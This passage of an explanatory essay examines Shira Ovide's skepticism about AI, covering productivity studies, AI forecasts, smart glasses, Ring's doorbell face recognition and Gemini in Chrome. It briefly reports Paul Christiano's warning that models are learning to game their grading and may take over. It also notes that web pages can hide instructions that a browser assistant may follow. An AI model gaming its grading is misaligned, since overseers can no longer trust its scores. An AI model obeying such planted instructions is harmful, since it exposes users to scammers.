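However, a model with a 50 percent success rate still fails half the time, and greater ability doesn't automatically produce more output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

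A large gain in coding speed can lead to a much smaller gain in output. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, of which 36 go to coding, and AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast. The coding now takes 13 hours, but the other 64 hours, spent deciding what to build, testing it and getting people to agree, are unchanged. The release takes 77 hours, so the team can produce about 30 percent more releases. Even if the coding took no time at all, the gain would be only 56 percent. This split of hours is invented to fit the study's figures, but whenever a company speeds up only one part of its work, the time taken by the other parts limits the overall gain.

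The study is about software, where people can at least start using a new tool overnight. Hospitals and courts will probably be slower. But the limit changes if AI agents learn to do the other 64 hours. METR reported that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

### False comfort

The most serious objection to mocking AI forecasts is in *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, which the technology journalist Casey Newton published in December 2024. He argued that some skeptics dwell on AI's mistakes, conclude that the technology is a dead end, and so excuse themselves from thinking about what happens if it keeps improving. His main example was the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, and he was not writing about Ovide.

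The objection does apply to Ovide's habit of asking "does it work today", because at METR's rate of improvement the answer is little guide to next year. A reader who has laughed at the purple line may also conclude that extinction is a silly subject. However, Ovide's argument about fiber-optic cable allowed for AI becoming as big as its promoters say, so she does not rely on its being a dead end. Newton's argument removes a bad reason for calm but does not give a reason to believe any particular forecast.

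Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI models on human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that training rewards models for scoring well instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Because he gave no probability, his forecast won't have been refuted if there is no takeover by November 2029. But researchers can already look for the gaming, whereas they have no similar way to test a forecast drawn as a line on a GDP chart.

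When a speaker is raising money, it is reasonable to suspect that warnings of extinction are a kind of advertising, since they imply that the product is powerful. *Are you feeling it?* comes close to suggesting this when it notes that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction a global priority, and that Musk puts the chance of annihilation at 20 percent. But this motive can't explain everyone's worry, and a company that wanted only to attract customers could choose a more appealing message. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says that people should discuss the dangers without "doomerism", by which he means both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about risk.

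Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan took a middle position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). Kapoor and Narayanan had rejected the idea of a "fast takeoff" the year before, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. In the newer essay, the three call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that people and organizations will set the pace of its effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. That would explain why the Riemann proof and a 30 percent rise in software releases could both come in the same year, since a computer can check a proof but can't confirm that an app is worth downloading.

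Their argument is strongest for the economy at large, where thousands of employers have to change how they work. It is weaker for AI companies, which have already reorganized around their own models. AI could speed up AI research inside a handful of firms while other businesses are still deciding whether to use it. The three take this possibility seriously, though they don't assume that it would lead to superintelligence. The takeover Christiano describes could happen without the rest of the economy adopting AI, so a slow rise in productivity is not evidence against it.

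## AI glasses, browser assistants and doorbells sold to consumers

In a 2025 Post column, *America can't quit smartphones. Smart glasses won't help.*, Ovide responded to the claim that AI glasses will free people from their phones. She wrote that technology executives had been promising this for more than ten years. She also contrasted the glasses, which add technology, with school phone bans, which remove it.

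### The promised escape from the phone

Gizmodo's *Sorry, Smart Glasses Will Not Save You From Your Phone* quotes a letter from the end of 2025 in which Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, argued for the glasses. He wrote that people had until now used screens that "take you away from the world around you", and that glasses with a display would make them choose between the screen and the world much less often. The idea is plausible, because a message at the edge of your vision takes only a glance, while a phone has to come out of a pocket, and then everything else on it can distract you.

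Ovide was right about the ten years. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin called the smartphone a "nervous habit" while promoting the Google Glass headset in 2013, according to The Verge. In 2023 the startup Humane offered the AI Pin, a $699 clip-on device that Fortune (2023) compared to dinner at a house where the parents make you eat your vegetables. Bars and cinemas banned Glass wearers, and Humane closed in early 2025, according to Scientific American's *AI's next battleground is your body*.

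Those failures don't prove that the next attempt will fail, since handheld computers disappointed buyers for years before the iPhone. Ovide had given a better reason for doubt in an earlier Times essay, which the New Zealand journalist Bill Bennett quotes at length in *NY Times says smartphones may be too good*. She suggested that phones might be so successful that nothing could displace them. In about a decade they had gone from a toy for rich enthusiasts to the only computer that billions of people had ever owned. A new device therefore "has to exist almost in opposition to the smartphone", because buyers already have a phone that does most things well enough. She admitted that she might look like a 19th-century futurist who couldn't imagine cars replacing horses.

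Meta's glasses pair with an app on the wearer's phone, so for now they supplement the phone rather than replace it. Bennett made a similar point about smartwatches. About 100 million people had an Apple Watch in 2021, by one estimate, but they used it as an extension of the phone. He disagreed with Ovide's view that phones were holding back innovation, and blamed the few companies that dominate the industry, along with slow progress in chips and batteries.

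### Who buys the glasses and what for

The glasses sell far better than Google Glass did. EssilorLuxottica, which owns Ray-Ban and makes the glasses with Meta, sold more than 7 million pairs in 2025, according to its *Q4/FY 2025 Results* (2026). UploadVR's *Meta & EssilorLuxottica Sold 7 Million Smart Glasses In 2025* put the total since the October 2023 launch at about 9 million. Meta shipped another 3.4 million in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research firm Omdia reported in EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026). That makes roughly 12 million pairs in under three years. Apple had sold more than 50 million iPhones by April 2010, when the iPhone was about the same age.

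Growth has also slowed. Omdia counted 127 percent more AI glasses worldwide in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, but EssilorLuxottica's revenue from wearables, including hearing devices, rose only 20 percent in the third quarter, to €486 million. Sales of the Ray-Ban Meta glasses grew more slowly than earlier in the year, according to the Reuters story *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*, published by KSL. At 20 percent annual growth from 7 million units, sales would take about 28 years to reach the roughly 1.2 billion smartphones that people buy each year. One quarter is weak evidence of a trend, though, and Google plans to launch Gemini glasses by the end of 2026.

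Surveys had suggested much more demand. In October 2025, *Smart glasses shouldn't be the next smartphones* (Thorbecke, 2025) cited an S&P Global poll across eight countries, including the US, China and India, in which 48.2 percent of people without smart glasses were interested in buying a pair within a year, though saying so did not commit them to buying. Omdia's next half-yearly figure for worldwide shipments was 4.2 million.

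None of these numbers measures whether owners look at their phones less. Gizmodo's reviewer, who tried many of the year's models, found himself no less distracted by his messages and thought the display was mainly a way to check a phone without anyone noticing. His is only one account, and comparing owners' phone use before and after they bought the glasses would provide much better evidence. The Irish Times (2026) observed that the function drawing the most attention was video recording, which has little to do with escaping a screen.

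The strongest case for the glasses is accessibility. Scientific American noted that they can read a menu aloud to a blind person or show live captions to someone who is hard of hearing. A phone can do some of this, but the user has to hold it up. Ovide's argument doesn't apply to these uses, because they give people a new ability and don't involve promises about their habits.

Her comparison with schools is sound but limited. Dodds reported in *The great cellphone purge in schools* that American states and school districts have often banned phones "bell to bell", and pupils pay nothing to try a ban. According to UnHerd, some pupils have got around the bans by bringing in Meta's Ray-Ban glasses, the supposed cure for phone use. But adults have no principal to collect their phones, and many need one for work or banking. They might reasonably pay for a device that did the necessary things without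 the tempting ones, but glasses that still need a phone nearby don't offer that.

AI glasses also affect people who never bought them. EconoTimes reported that in October 2026 the European Data Protection Board recommended noticeable recording indicators on the glasses, such as lights or sounds, because they look so ordinary that people nearby may not realize a camera is on. Norway's government said it would propose a temporary ban on the glasses in places such as schools, parks and beaches.

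### Why a doorbell has to scan strangers

Ovide had made bystanders the center of a column on October 3, 2025. Ring, Amazon's doorbell and camera company, was about to introduce Familiar Faces, a feature that tells owners "Emma is at the door" where they would once have learned only that a person was there. The headline, as reproduced with Ovide (2025), in *Amazon's Ring plans to scan everyone's face at the door*, sounds overstated for an optional feature that recognizes friends. It is accurate wherever an owner has turned the feature on, because of how the matching works:

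1. The owner sees a friend in a video and labels her "Emma".
2. Ring's software measures Emma's face, turns the measurements into a string of numbers called a faceprint, and saves it under her name.
3. Later, someone comes to the door. The camera detects a person, but the software can't yet tell who it is.
4. To find out, the software makes a faceprint of the visitor and compares it with every saved one.
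5. If one is close enough, the owner gets an alert with a name. If none is, the visitor is a stranger, whose face the software has by then already measured.

Better engineering can't remove the fourth step, because the software can determine that a visitor is not Emma only by making the comparison. Ring could, however, delete the stranger's faceprint immediately afterward. In written answers to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Ring (2025) said that it removes an unnamed profile only if the person stays away for as long as the owner stores video, which is 30 to 180 days. The system therefore eventually deletes the profile of someone who walks past once, but it keeps the profile of a mail carrier who comes every day unless the owner deletes it.

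Amazon says the feature stays off until the owner enables it, and that owners can delete any profile. It also says Ring encrypts the data, restricts access to it and does not use it to train its models. A spokeswoman told Ovide that Ring would not offer the feature in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon, where the law is strict.

Ring's answers about consent are weaker. EFF asked whether Ring would seek permission from anyone besides the camera's owner, and Ring pointed to a message in its app reminding customers to obey laws that may require it. Ring runs the scanning but leaves consent to homeowners, who can hardly ask every passerby. EFF also asked whether Ring could find every camera that had seen a particular face if the police compelled it to, and Ring answered "No." Three months later, Ring's Super Bowl advertisement promoted Search Party, which looks for a lost dog across a neighborhood's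 cameras, as described in beSpacific's *No One, Including Our Furry Friends, Will Be Safer* (2026). This doesn't contradict Ring's answer about people, but Ring processes faces on remote servers, so it could probably add a search for people later without replacing anyone's camera.

Ovide's column relies heavily on critics, quoting three privacy advocates and one company spokeswoman but nobody who wanted the feature. One of the advocates, Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, said that peeking outside or checking ordinary footage was good enough. That is true for most people, but a blind resident would gain a lot from hearing a visitor's name.

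Schroeder also called the technology error-prone, and comparing each visitor with many saved faces makes mistakes more likely. Ring allows about 50 saved faces per account, according to Levine (2026), in *Amazon Ring 'Familiar Faces' Facial Recognition Class Action*. If the software wrongly matched one pair of faces in 10,000, a hypothetical rate, a stranger compared with 50 faces would have about a 1 in 200 chance of setting off an alert with the wrong name. A house that ten strangers pass each day would then get a false alert about every three weeks. For any small error rate, comparing a stranger with 50 saved faces instead of one makes a wrong match about 50 times as likely.

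Ring began rolling out facial recognition in the United States in December 2025, according to *Amazon's Ring Adds Facial Recognition, Raising Privacy Questions* (Jungco, 2025). In June 2026 Charles Sigwalt, a Virginia man, sued Amazon in federal court in Washington State, alleging that Ring cameras had captured his face while he visited friends and relatives. He wants at least $5 million for a proposed nationwide class. Amazon and Ring asked the court in September to dismiss the case, arguing that the plaintiffs hadn't shown that Ring processed their own faces, and couldn't use broader state laws to create biometric claims that lawmakers never authorized, according to *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit* (Kimery, 2026).

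The first argument is hard for anyone in Sigwalt's position to rebut, because a visitor who gets no notice of a scan will struggle to prove that it happened. The second is consistent with what Ovide had told her readers, that most of the United States does not legally require permission to collect a faceprint. No court has found the feature unlawful.

Competitors have not been deterred from offering facial recognition. Google already had it on its Nest cameras when Ovide wrote, and *Google Nest Facial Recognition Lawsuits Over Familiar Faces* (Levine, 2026) reports that three lawsuits over the feature are now a single case. *Your Face on File* (SmarterArticles, 2026) notes that in October 2026 Apple announced cameras and a doorbell that can recognize familiar faces.

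### A free button in the browser

Ovide was kinder about another Google product. In September 2025, Google was adding its Gemini assistant to Chrome, barely a week after an American judge decided that it didn't have to sell the browser. The analyst Benedict Evans noted this in his newsletter *21 September 2025* (Evans, 2025), where he also called distribution the current battlefield for consumers' attention.

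In Bluesky posts that fall, Ovide questioned the way companies sell AI as both safety and productivity. These goals can conflict. A browser keeps people safe largely through blocks and warnings, while an assistant saves them time by reading their pages and, eventually, acting on them. That gives scammers a new target, because a malicious page can contain hidden instructions that the assistant may follow. Google could still deliver both, but each claim needs its own evidence, such as fewer people losing money to fraud for safety and less time spent on a task for productivity.

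She also argued that a free feature in the most popular browser has a large practical advantage over AI agents that people have to pay for and set up. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, such as browsing and buying, with little supervision.) She reasoned the same way in her balloon column, where the cheap phone mattered more than the ingenious balloon because people could get the phone. If an agent saved an hour a week for the 2 percent of people who set it up, while a free button saved five minutes a week for 30 percent, the button would save more time in total.

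The agents of late 2026 only partly support her argument. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, require the payment and setup she had in mind. OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on December 2, Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026), and users have to connect their own accounts before Dots can do much with them. But Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts with its Muse agent in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026). That is about one person in 40, which is a lot for a new product that requires setup. Meta could also promote Muse to its enormous existing audience, so Muse's success is only weak evidence against the importance of distribution.

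### What a billion users show

The industry's simplest answer to skepticism like Ovide's is that people use these products. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). A month later, Alphabet said the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (October 2026).

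OpenAI's figure is more impressive, partly because it counts weekly users rather than monthly ones. Someone who opens an app once a month always appears in a monthly count but has only about a one in four chance of appearing in the count for a given week. ChatGPT also became popular before OpenAI had a browser or phone operating system to promote it, so most of its users had to go looking for it. When hundreds of millions of people return to a product every week, they are very probably getting something out of it, and a critic who called it useless would have to explain why they return.

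The count of users doesn't measure how much they benefit. It counts a student who works through a calculus course the same as someone who asks for a birthday rhyme, and it doesn't show whether the answers were right or whether an ordinary search would have done as well. Even heavier use doesn't necessarily mean more finished work, as the study of programmers' software releases found. Payment is better evidence of value, and millions of people spent their own money on the glasses.

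User counts are least informative when a company builds AI into something people already use. Google has been replacing its older voice assistant with Gemini on Android phones, so some of Gemini's users may have pressed the same button as before. Ovide's point about Chrome is that a free, preinstalled feature can beat a better product that takes effort to set up. A large audience may therefore reflect a feature's placement as much as its quality. It would be more informative to know how many people keep using the feature after the company gives them an easy way to turn it off.

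The doorbell's popularity does not answer Ovide's objection, which concerned people who walk past the camera rather than those who chose it. Each additional owner who turns on Familiar Faces adds another door where passersby have no say.
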